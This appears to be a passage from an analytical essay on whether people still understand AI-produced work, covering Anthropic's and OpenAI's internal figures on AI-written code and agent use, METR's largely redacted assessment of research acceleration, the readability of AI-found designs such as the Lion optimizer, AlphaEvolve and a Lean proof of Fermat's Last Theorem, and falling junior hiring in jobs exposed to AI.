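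By about the eighth week, these students' simplest changes were breaking things. Storey does not mention whether they used AI. She says only that they were moving quickly to add features and meet deadlines. The case is therefore better evidence that a team can build more than it understands within two months than that AI causes this. As in the later accounts, the students discovered the problem only when they tried to change something.

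### Anthropic's figures on its own code

Anthropic publishes more detail than most companies about how much of its work it has handed to AI. It could attribute more than 80% of the lines of code merged into production in May 2026 to Claude, up from low single digits before February 2025. People wrote only part of the rest, which also includes code generated by ordinary programs.

The eightfold rise in output compares the typical engineer in the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more lines of code are not necessarily more useful work. The number of lines still matters for comprehension debt, because somebody has to read even the lines that weren't worth writing to understand them.

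In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude accounted for over 90% of code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. That would be more than a fivefold increase in one quarter, although the two documents may count code differently. An engineer who once spent 3.2 hours a week on review, as Google's developers did in 2016, would need 144 hours a week to read 45 times as much code at the same speed. Anthropic's engineers must be leaving most of this code unread or reading it far faster than the recommended rates.

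Anthropic defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. As evidence that Claude's code works, it reports that staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than a year ago. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged these sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did the job without needing corrections. But an engineer who no longer follows the work will also correct it less, so the drop in corrections could partly reflect a loss of understanding.

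The evidence that other engineers can understand the code is staff opinion. Many at Anthropic think Claude's code was worse than human-written code in late 2025 and is now about as good, though Anthropic says there isn't full consensus. Even if they are right, engineers would still have to read the code to understand it.

Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic says people struggle to hold so much unfamiliar context in their heads at once. The fall in errors is good evidence that the fixes worked, but Anthropic does not report how many of the fixes anyone studied.

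In the other example, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found that a debugging option was responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. The team probably understood its system better afterwards, because it had learned a specific cause of the crashes that anyone could check.

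Claude also leads some longer tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnoses, repairs and tests a broken pipeline, then asks an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The engineer's approval is a useful safeguard only if they understand the pipeline well enough to recognize a bad fix.

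In a research project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Explaining why would require understanding what made the method work in the original experiments, which is harder for people who didn't design them.

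### Automated review and the people left to review

Claude now reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat website. The company's engineers had missed all of those bugs.

The reviewer would also have missed about two-thirds of them, and Anthropic does not report how many false alarms it raised. The test covered a website's code, not the code that trains models. Anthropic attributes that website code to its engineers, and the reviewer might do worse on code that Claude wrote if both make the same mistakes. A change that Claude both writes and reviews may also leave nobody at the company who knows the code.

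Anthropic expects that once AI-written code is as good as human-written code, people will stop writing code and only review it. If they can't review as fast as Claude writes, review will become the bottleneck in AI development, and Anthropic says human code review is already a bottleneck. The admission is notable because the company benefits from looking fast. It also suggests that people were still doing enough review in mid-2026 to slow development. If the bottleneck later disappeared, outsiders would need to know whether people had become better at reviewing or had stopped doing it.

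One Anthropic employee said they had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks for no apparent reason, and added, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This closely resembles the developers' accounts, in which people discover their lack of understanding when something fails. Anthropic selected this one person's comment and published it with permission, so it doesn't show how many colleagues feel the same.

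A third employee wrote about the small favours people used to ask of each other, such as help getting a script to run. Claude is faster and nobody owes it anything in return, but the employee called each request that now goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration".

### What OpenAI's researchers report

The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that researchers asked fewer questions on one of the main internal channels for getting technical help from other teams. Attendance also declined at the office hours that several teams held for researchers whose experiments weren't working, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where researchers began asking these questions instead.

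OpenAI presents the drop in questions to experts as progress on a bottleneck, and asking an agent is faster than waiting for office hours. But in office hours, experts also learned what other researchers were doing and what confused them, and researchers learned whom to ask next time. The drop doesn't show whether researchers learn more or less from an agent's answer than from a colleague's.

Agent work has grown quickly. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. The Rundown AI reports an average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day in October, or almost 46 hours of agent activity. A researcher who spent eight hours checking it would have about ten minutes for each agent-hour. Much of that activity may not need checking, since agents spend time on failed attempts and on watching programs run, but no researcher could follow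 it all step by step.

OpenAI's agents still often need help with longer tasks. Over the six months before the September report, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By October, according to The Rundown AI, agents completed an estimated 35% of delegated tasks of that length without anyone stepping in, up from 13% in March. For tasks of two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% to 46%.

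The mix of tasks changed over the same period, so researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. If so, some of the improvement reflects growth in human understanding of what agents can and can't do. Agents' performance varies widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model to answer users.

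Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", poor work that AI produces in quantity. These complaints are mildly reassuring, because people have to understand the subject to recognise a bad analysis. They also suggest that researchers can't yet hand an experiment to an agent and accept its conclusion without checking it.

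The interviews indicate that agents are beginning to contribute ideas as well as labour. Researchers said that the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra came from people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage over agents in coming up with ideas would last. Researchers can fully understand an idea that came from an agent, but they have to find out which alternatives were rejected and why, which they would usually know if they had thought of the idea themselves.

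In a survey of 101 people for the same report, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. Because the trade was hypothetical, the figure is better evidence of enthusiasm than of productivity. The question was about getting work done, and respondents may not have considered how much knowledge the team would lose with those colleagues.

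### The limits of staff surveys

Surveys have asked AI company staff mainly about their output, and even those answers are doubtful. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

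Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to state how large it believes the speed-up is and to define it precisely. It suggests that, ideally, a third party should survey or interview the staff. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of model use, which Anthropic cited in its February risk report. METR found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the small sample, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

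Asking engineers how well they understand their systems would probably be even less reliable. They can time at least some of their work, but they may not discover a gap in their understanding until something breaks.

### METR's assessment and the redacted evidence

METR has also seen much more of Anthropic's internal data than the public has. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

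METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is a combined score on many benchmarks, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. People were therefore still closely involved in those parts, although that doesn't show how well they understood them.

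Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The concern is reasonable because a description of a better training method could help a competitor copy it.

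According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions cover estimates of progress in algorithms, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, especially regrets losing the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers might have learned from it whether human review still limits how fast Anthropic can develop models. METR still had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence, so readers know roughly what is missing.

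Publishing everything would still not have settled the matter. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what to make of it. Part of the difficulty is that AI development is hard to understand even with the data at hand.

Anthropic's public statements were also less informative than its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but left out how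 close that estimate was to two. This mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold for accelerated research as an early warning. METR (2026) agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Outsiders can check more when a company publishes the work itself. OpenAI released a set of AI-produced mathematical results on 6 October 2026, including machine-checkable versions of many proofs. The Rundown AI found in the project's public revision history that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Anyone can see what changed and read the corrected arguments. By contrast, only Anthropic and METR can examine the evidence behind METR's main estimate.

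### The missing measure of staff understanding

Neither Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* nor OpenAI's September report measures how well staff understand the code, design choices or research findings that agents produce. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has sections on agent use, labour costs, how researchers spend their time, research activity, researchers' views on AI, lines of code, experiments and benchmark scores, but none of the headings refers to staff understanding.

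The closest substitutes for direct measures of understanding are figures on how often people intervene in agents' work and comments from individual employees. Interventions show that someone is paying attention, but a person can interrupt an agent because the output looks wrong without knowing why. The comments are more direct evidence, but there are only a handful.

Companies may have published no measure of understanding because it is harder to collect than their other figures. They can record data on code, running time and experiments automatically, but to measure understanding they would have to take researchers away from their work and test them. The lack of a published measure does not show that understanding at these companies is poor. However, outsiders who follow the growth of AI-written code from quarter to quarter cannot tell how many engineers could explain a given part of it.

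## How readable AI-designed algorithms, architectures and proofs are

Outsiders can't test the staff of AI companies, but they can inspect some of what AI systems have designed. There are three separate questions to ask about a design: whether a person can read it, whether anyone can say why it works, and whether anyone needed to know that before using it. The answers can be very different, as they are for the diabetes drug metformin. Chemists can draw its molecule, and millions of people have taken it over more than 70 years, but nobody fully understands how it works, as the biologist Matthew Carter notes in *The Legibility Problem*.

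### The search that found Lion

Lion is an optimizer, the rule that adjusts a network's parameters during training. At each step, the training program calculates a gradient for every parameter, which measures how steeply the network's error would rise or fall if that parameter were raised. The optimizer uses these gradients to change the parameters. For years, most developers have used AdamW, an optimizer that people designed.

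*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a computer search for a better optimizer than AdamW. The search started from a thousand copies of AdamW, written as a short program. It repeatedly picked two programs at random, copied the better one and made a random change to the copy, such as inserting a statement or altering a number. The changed copy then replaced the oldest program. To score each program, the system used it to train a tiny network for up to 20 minutes. The search used no language model, and the scoring did not reward programs for making sense. Late in a run, about 70% of the statements in the programs had no effect on the result.

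The program that became Lion had 21 statements. In the table below, w is a parameter of the network, g is its gradient, and lr is the learning rate, which controls the size of each step. The program carries m and v from one step to the next, and u is the resulting change to w. The letters a to d are temporary values. The table rounds the numbers and shortens some names.

| | Statement | What became of it |
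|---|---|---|
| 1 | g ← clip(g, lr) | Removed after a test |
| 2 | m ← clip(m, lr) | No effect |
| 3 | a ← √0.627 | No effect |
| 4 | b ← sign(v) | No effect |
| 5 | b ← v − v | No effect |
| 6 | g ← arcsin(g) | Removed after a test |
| 7 | m ← 0.1g + 0.9v | Kept |
| 8 | c ← m² | Became part of sign(m) |
| 9 | v ← 1.109m − 0.109g | Merged with statement 7 |
| 10 | a ← tanh(a) | No effect |
| 11 | lr ← 0.000217 × lr | Became an adjustable setting |
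| 12 | u ← m × lr | Kept |
| 13 | c ← √c | Became part of sign(m) |
| 14 | u ← u / c | Became part of sign(m) |
| 15 | d ← 0.46 × lr | Became an adjustable setting |
| 16 | c ← c² | No effect |
| 17 | d ← d × w | Kept |
| 18 | m ← cosh(u) | Removed, since the next step overwrites m |
| 19 | lr ← tan(1.457) | No effect |
| 20 | u ← u + d | Kept |
| 21 | lr ← cos(a) | No effect |

Software found the eight statements with no effect by tracing which ones the outputs depended on. People made most of the remaining simplifications. They saw that dividing a number by the square root of its square leaves only its sign, so three statements amounted to one simple operation. They deleted the clip and arcsin statements because experiments showed that the results were just as good without them, though the experiments didn't explain why.

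Together, statements 7 and 9 multiply the old value of v by 0.9 × 1.109, which is 0.998. Chen and colleagues also rounded the two constants to roughly 0.9 and 1.1, which gives 0.99, and made that the default. This seemingly small change means the rule averages gradients over about 100 steps instead of more than 500, so the published rule is partly a human edit of what the search found.

### The final rule

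Lion does three calculations for each parameter at step t:

cₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − ηₜ(sign(cₜ) + λθₜ₋₁)

mₜ = β₂mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ

The symbols mean:

- θ is the parameter, which the table called w.
- g is its gradient.
- m is the momentum, a running average of past gradients that starts at zero.
- c is a blend of the momentum and the newest gradient.
- β₁ and β₂ set how much weight the past gets, and are normally 0.9 and 0.99.
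- η is the learning rate.
- λ is the strength of the weight decay, a steady pull of every parameter towards zero.
- sign(c) is 1 if c is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero.

Suppose a parameter is 0.5, its momentum is 0.02 and its new gradient is −0.1. Then c is 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.008. This is positive, so the parameter goes down. With η at 0.0001 and λ at 0.1, it falls by 0.0001 × (1 + 0.05), to 0.499895. The newest gradient alone would have raised the parameter, but the earlier ones outweighed it. If the momentum and the gradient had both been a thousand times larger, the parameter would have moved by the same amount.

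Unlike Lion, AdamW scales each parameter's step by an estimate of how large that parameter's gradients usually are, so it has to store a second number for every parameter. Because Lion needs less memory, the team could train one image model on eight chips instead of 16.

Someone who reads Lion's update rule can predict and adjust its behaviour to some extent, and these are two of the three abilities that make up understanding. Lion's steps are usually larger than AdamW's, so it needs a lower learning rate. The pull towards zero is multiplied by that rate, so λ has to go up to compensate. In one of the team's image experiments, the best learning rate for Lion was a tenth of AdamW's and the best λ was ten times as high. Explaining why Lion does well has turned out to be harder.

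### Why Lion works

Chen and colleagues offered the intuition that the sign operation adds noise, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. In one comparison, an image model trained with Lion had a higher error on the training data than one trained with AdamW (0.75 against 0.61), but classified more new images correctly (77.4% against 75.5%). Its error also rose less when the researchers randomly disturbed its parameters.

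They also tested which parts of the rule mattered. When they replaced β₁ and β₂ with a single constant, accuracy on another image task fell from 79.5% to 78.2%, below AdamW's 78.9%. This is good evidence that the rule needs two constants, though it doesn't explain why.

A separate group at the University of Texas at Austin, Chen, Liu and colleagues, worked out what problem the rule solves. *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts* proves that Lion looks for the lowest error among networks whose parameters all lie between −1/λ and 1/λ. The reason for the limit is easy to see in the formula. If a parameter θ is above 1/λ, the pull towards zero, λθ, is greater than 1. The sign term is never more than 1, so the parameter shrinks. In an experiment with λ at 10, all of a small network's parameters were within 0.1 of zero after about 200 steps.

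The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the process settles. According to *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025), the human-designed AdamW appears to obey a similar limit but lacks such a function, so nobody can prove in the same way that it settles. In this respect, people understand the machine-found rule better than AdamW.

But knowing what problem Lion solves doesn't explain why it often beats AdamW. When the original team trained a large language model, they set λ to 0.01, which allows parameters of up to 100. Parameters in such networks are normally far smaller, so the limit could hardly have mattered. Results on how fast Lion converges don't explain its advantage either. *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) cites a bound that shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of steps. Halving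 the bound takes 16 times as many steps, so it is little help in predicting which optimizer will perform better in practice.

Other explanations concern the gradients. *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss* (2025) finds that AdamW's memory of past gradients works against good generalisation, while Lion's does not, and suggests this may partly explain Lion's advantage. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, note that language data occasionally produces enormous gradients. An optimizer that uses only the sign limits their damage. Yu and colleagues nonetheless write that "we still lack a complete theoretical understanding" of Lion's advantage.

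Researchers disagree about what needs explaining. Yu and colleagues say Lion's advantage is greatest for language models and smaller for images. But the original team reported some of its clearest gains on images, and on its largest language dataset it found no difference in how well the models predicted text. It also found Lion less sensitive than AdamW to the choice of settings, whereas *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns that Lion's performance can depend strongly on them. Lion's update rule fits in three lines, but after three years of work researchers have only partial explanations for it, some of which are hard to reconcile.

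Google didn't need this theory to start using Lion, and was already training the model that predicts clicks on search advertisements with it when the original paper came out. The theory became useful later because, unlike a good test score, an explanation of one design can help researchers understand another. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* extends the Texas group's analysis to Muon, a newer optimizer designed by people, and shows that Muon also keeps a network's parameters within a limit.

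### AlphaEvolve and the scheduling rule

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system announced in May 2025, also keeps a population of programs and improves it by selection. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model modifies some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. Because the model was trained on human code, the programs tend to resemble it, with sensible names and comments.

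One rule found by AlphaEvolve helps Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, Google had been using the rule for more than a year, and it was freeing an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Google could have used a neural network to make these decisions, but preferred a rule its engineers could read. The announcement lists the benefits as "interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment".

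These advantages matter in practice because so much else depends on the system. If jobs pile up on the wrong machines, an engineer can put the numbers into the rule and see why. The engineer can also work out how the rule will treat a new kind of machine before installing it. With a neural network, the engineer could only try examples and hope they covered the important cases. Neither task requires knowing why the rule beats its rivals, which presumably depends on the particular mix of jobs Google runs.

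People need little explanation to rely on AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result. The school method of multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers takes 64 multiplications. A method from 1969 takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. A mathematician can check it by expanding the algebra, without knowing where it came from or why 48 multiplications are enough.

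The program that found this method is harder to explain. The *AlphaEvolve* paper prints the changes the system made to a simple starting program over 15 rounds. These changes, in effect a new training recipe, add random noise in several places, push the numbers towards whole and half values, and make one threshold rise and fall in a regular cycle. A programmer could read them in less than an hour, and comments give a purpose for many of them. But to learn which ones mattered, someone would have to remove them one at a time, as the Lion team did with its two constants.

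The comments are also an uncertain guide. One is a suggestion to increase the scale of the starting numbers slightly to encourage exploration, but the code just below it multiplies the scale by 0.2, which makes it smaller. The increase may be relative to an intermediate version that the paper doesn't print. Either way, someone who read only the comments could misunderstand what the program does.

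AlphaEvolve's programs can also be much longer than Lion. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* quotes a description of algorithms "spanning hundreds of lines of code". A careful reader covering 200 lines an hour could still finish one in a morning, but users who only want speed may have little reason to read it. Google DeepMind (2026) reports, for example, that the software company Schrödinger used AlphaEvolve to make its models of the forces between atoms train and run about four times as fast.

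### Learning rules inside a neural network

Lion and the scheduling rule are readable partly because people decided in advance that the answer would be a program. In DiscoRL, another Google DeepMind project, researchers searched for a better reinforcement learning rule but chose to represent it as a neural network (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*). The network takes in a learner's experience, such as its moves in an Atari game, and determines how the learner should change.

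The AI researcher Joel Lehman (2025) explains in a *Nature* commentary that the system estimated how each small change to this network would affect learning, then made the changes that helped. The resulting rule beat several human-designed rules, including on some tasks that had not been used to develop it. Lehman attributes the rule to many small improvements driven by test results rather than to insight.

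Nobody can read this rule as a formula, but Oh and colleagues could partly describe what it responds to. It predicts aspects of the near future, including when a large reward is coming and how uncertain the learner will be about its next action. This description doesn't explain why those predictions improve learning.

An earlier project in the same field produced rules that people could explain. Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) describes a search over formulas that produced two improvements on DQN, a standard method that tends to overestimate how much reward an action will bring. One of the new rules underestimates the reward instead, and the other approaches the true value slowly, without overshooting. When the search started from scratch, it rediscovered a known method. DiscoRL came later and was more powerful, but much of the difference in readability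 comes from the form its designers chose for the rule.

### Designs found by agents

Agents built on language models can explain their designs in words, though the explanation may be wrong. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu et al., 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that designs network architectures, the plans for how a network's parts connect. It ran 1,773 experiments and produced 106 designs that Liu and colleagues considered new and competitive. Each design is ordinary code, and the system writes down a motivation for it, but a design can score well for reasons unrelated to that motivation. Liu and colleagues could describe which components the better designs tended to share, but this doesn't explain why any single design scored well.

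In Anthropic's April 2026 project on weak models supervising stronger ones, people could read the agents' code. But the method had trouble at production scale, which suggests that nobody had identified the conditions it depended on.

The Lion team also found that, as a search continued, its programs often kept improving on the tiny test networks while getting worse on larger ones. This began early in half of 50 runs. The team therefore tested promising programs on a task ten times larger, then tested the ones that passed on a task a hundred times larger. This let them choose a rule that worked at scale without knowing why it did. The method takes a lot of computation, though, and it can't show what will happen at a scale nobody has tried.

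### Proofs that nobody has to read

Mathematical proofs written in the language Lean are detailed enough for a computer to check every step, so nobody has to read them. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The agents took 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

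The proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. At 200 lines an hour, reading the shorter version would take 52,500 hours, or about 26 years of full-time work. A sceptic can trust the result without reading it all, by checking that the opening line states Fermat's theorem, that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, and that the checking software is sound. Two independent programs also checked the proof.

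However, people already knew why the theorem is true. The agents followed a published version of the argument that Andrew Wiles completed in the 1990s. If a solution existed, mathematicians could use it to construct an unusual curve. Wiles's method shows that this curve would have to correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet then shows that the form would have to belong to a family with no members, so no solution can exist. A mathematician can learn this argument from papers and books without reading the Lean files.

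The Lean version is still not easy to work with. Anthropic says it is not yet in a form that Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean proofs, would accept. But the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalise the same theorem, said proofs like this are now robust enough for others to build on. Both can be true because a later proof can use a theorem from the collection without anyone reading how the agents proved it.

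One episode shows that people could still recognise the ideas in the proof. On the sixth day, a human reviewer commented that the agents had at one stage used an argument the mathematician Barry Mazur made in 1977, not his better-known one from 1978. Claude reread its finished proof and agreed. Anthropic has not independently checked Claude's account. If it is right, the agents had completed that part of the proof before identifying which human argument it matched.

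The agents also needed a readable account of the project. Anthropic reports that in early attempts the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded how the theorems depended on one another and described each one in ordinary language. A large project written entirely by AI may therefore still include a guide that people can use, because the agents need one too.

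Fermat's Last Theorem is an easy case for human understanding, since the explanation came first. An OpenAI system's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is a better test. Computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis for years. It held that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT, a puzzle in which a long list of simple either-or conditions must all be true at once, grows exponentially with the number of variables.

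This proof also came with a version that Lean had checked, but there was no human argument to consult instead. Researchers still posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Simplifying a proof requires seeing which parts are unnecessary, so this is fairly strong evidence that experts had understood the main idea, though AI may have helped them. Few results attract so many capable readers in their first week, so a less famous proof could easily remain in its original form.

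Anthropic argues that a formal proof should not replace an explanation that people can follow, but may be the only practical way for mathematicians to keep up with AI's output. Mathematicians who read Wiles's proof to check it also learned its methods, whereas with Lean they can be sure of a result at once and put off learning from it indefinitely.

### Whether stronger AI will be harder to follow

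Carter expects the problem to grow as AI improves. He compares science with chess, where the best engines often play "too far past the human frontier" for anyone to understand fully. Players trust the engines because they win. For a time, a person working with a computer could beat either one alone, but after DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself the game in 2017, a human partner added nothing. Carter thinks AI science is now approaching the stage where such partnerships are useful and won't stay there long. AI scientists would have no reason of their own to use human concepts, and they might develop new ones faster than people could learn them.

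The cases so far don't show a steady decline in legibility. Random editing produced the clutter in Lion's original program, while AlphaEvolve's language model, a more capable designer, wrote commented code. DiscoRL, the least readable design here, came from neither random editing nor a language model. The AI that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis was far more capable than any of these systems, and people quickly improved on its proof. Legibility seems to have depended more on what people asked for than on how capable the AI was. An AI asked for a proof has to include every step, unlike a chess engine, which only has to produce a winning move.

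This is limited evidence against Carter, because the cases are few and differ in many ways besides capability. Today's language models also learned from human writing, which makes them more likely to use human concepts. Later models might learn more from trial and error, as AlphaZero did. Carter could fairly reply that one would expect AI's work to still be readable during the partnership stage.

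Carter's claim that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed" is less convincing. Google deployed Lion before anyone had a theory of it, and doctors prescribe metformin without a full account of its mechanism. Carter answers that metformin came out of a long chain of human experiments, but those experiments provided evidence that the drug was safe and effective, not an explanation of how it works. People could collect the same kind of evidence about an AI's discovery. The cases better fit a weaker claim, that legibility can make a design easier to deploy even when it isn't essential, as Google's reasons for choosing a readable scheduling rule show.

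Chess also gives some reason for hope. Carter notes that today's top grandmasters are stronger than those of any earlier generation because they study the engines. They have learned a great deal from play that they can't fully explain. But this took years of study in a game whose rules stayed the same, whereas people who work on AI have to study designs that the next model may soon replace.

### The designs that people publish

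These examples probably make AI's designs look more readable than they are, because researchers tend to publish the ones they managed to describe. The Lion team restricted its search to programs that would be easy to analyse, and then chose Lion partly for its simplicity. In the 2021 project on reinforcement learning, Google Research analysed two of the rules it found and released the top 1,000 for others to investigate. Such papers rarely mention rules that worked just as well but that nobody could explain.

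Commercial secrecy adds to the problem, because the designs that matter most to frontier AI are training methods that companies keep from their competitors. Some may be as simple as Lion, but outsiders have no way to tell.

Researchers could measure part of this effect with collections like the one from 2021. They could draw 50 of the 1,000 rules at random, give several experts a fixed time to study each one, and ask them to predict how it would behave on a new task. The share of rules whose behavior the experts predicted correctly would be a fairer estimate of legibility than any list of published successes.

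## Hiring and enrolment figures and the future supply of experts

Even a readable design is useful only to people trained to read it. Much of that training happens at work, so figures on junior hiring and computing degrees may indicate early how many experts there will be in ten or twenty years.

### How a shortage of experts could develop

In many professions, newcomers start with tasks that are routine but still take some thought. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) gives debugging code and reviewing legal documents as examples. A junior programmer who fixes small bugs does something the company needs and learns how its program works and how such programs fail. After some years, the programmer can design a system or judge somebody else's design.

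AI may take over these routine tasks first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) distinguishes codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and mentoring. Language models learned from text, so they may replace codified knowledge more easily, and most of what new graduates know is codified. If an agent can fix small bugs, a company has less reason to hire a junior programmer. The company loses little at first because it still has its senior staff. The shortage appears when they leave, because nobody has trained their replacements.

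A company also has little reason to prevent this on its own, because it pays to train juniors who may later leave for a competitor.

### A worked example

The following example shows how long the delay could be. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that:

- companies in a field hire 1,000 juniors a year
- 60% of the juniors become experts after eight years, and the rest leave the field
- experts work for another 20 years and then retire

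The field gains 600 experts a year and loses 600 to retirement, so it always has 600 × 20, or 12,000. Suppose hiring falls to 800 a year for ten years and then recovers.

| Year | Juniors hired | New experts | Total experts at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 1,000 | 600 | 12,000 |
| 8 | 800 | 600 | 12,000 |
| 10 | 800 | 480 | 11,760 |
| 18 | 1,000 | 480 | 10,800 |
| 28 | 1,000 | 600 | 10,800 |
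| 38 | 1,000 | 600 | 12,000 |

For eight years the number of experts doesn't change. By the end of year 10, just before hiring recovers, the field has lost only 2% of its experts. But it keeps losing them for another eight years, until it is 10% short, and it doesn't fully recover until year 38. Companies that waited for an obvious shortage before hiring again would have waited far too long.

The example assumes that the field always needs the same number of experts. If AI could do the experts' work by year 18, the shortage might not matter. If people still had to review eight times as much output, even 12,000 experts might be too few.

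### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the first version of their study in August 2025 and have updated it since. They use records from ADP, a payroll company. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at firms that appear in the data throughout the period from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, then track employment by age.

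Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by 4%.

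The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. This is what the theory about training predicts. The declines occurred mainly in occupations where people have AI do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

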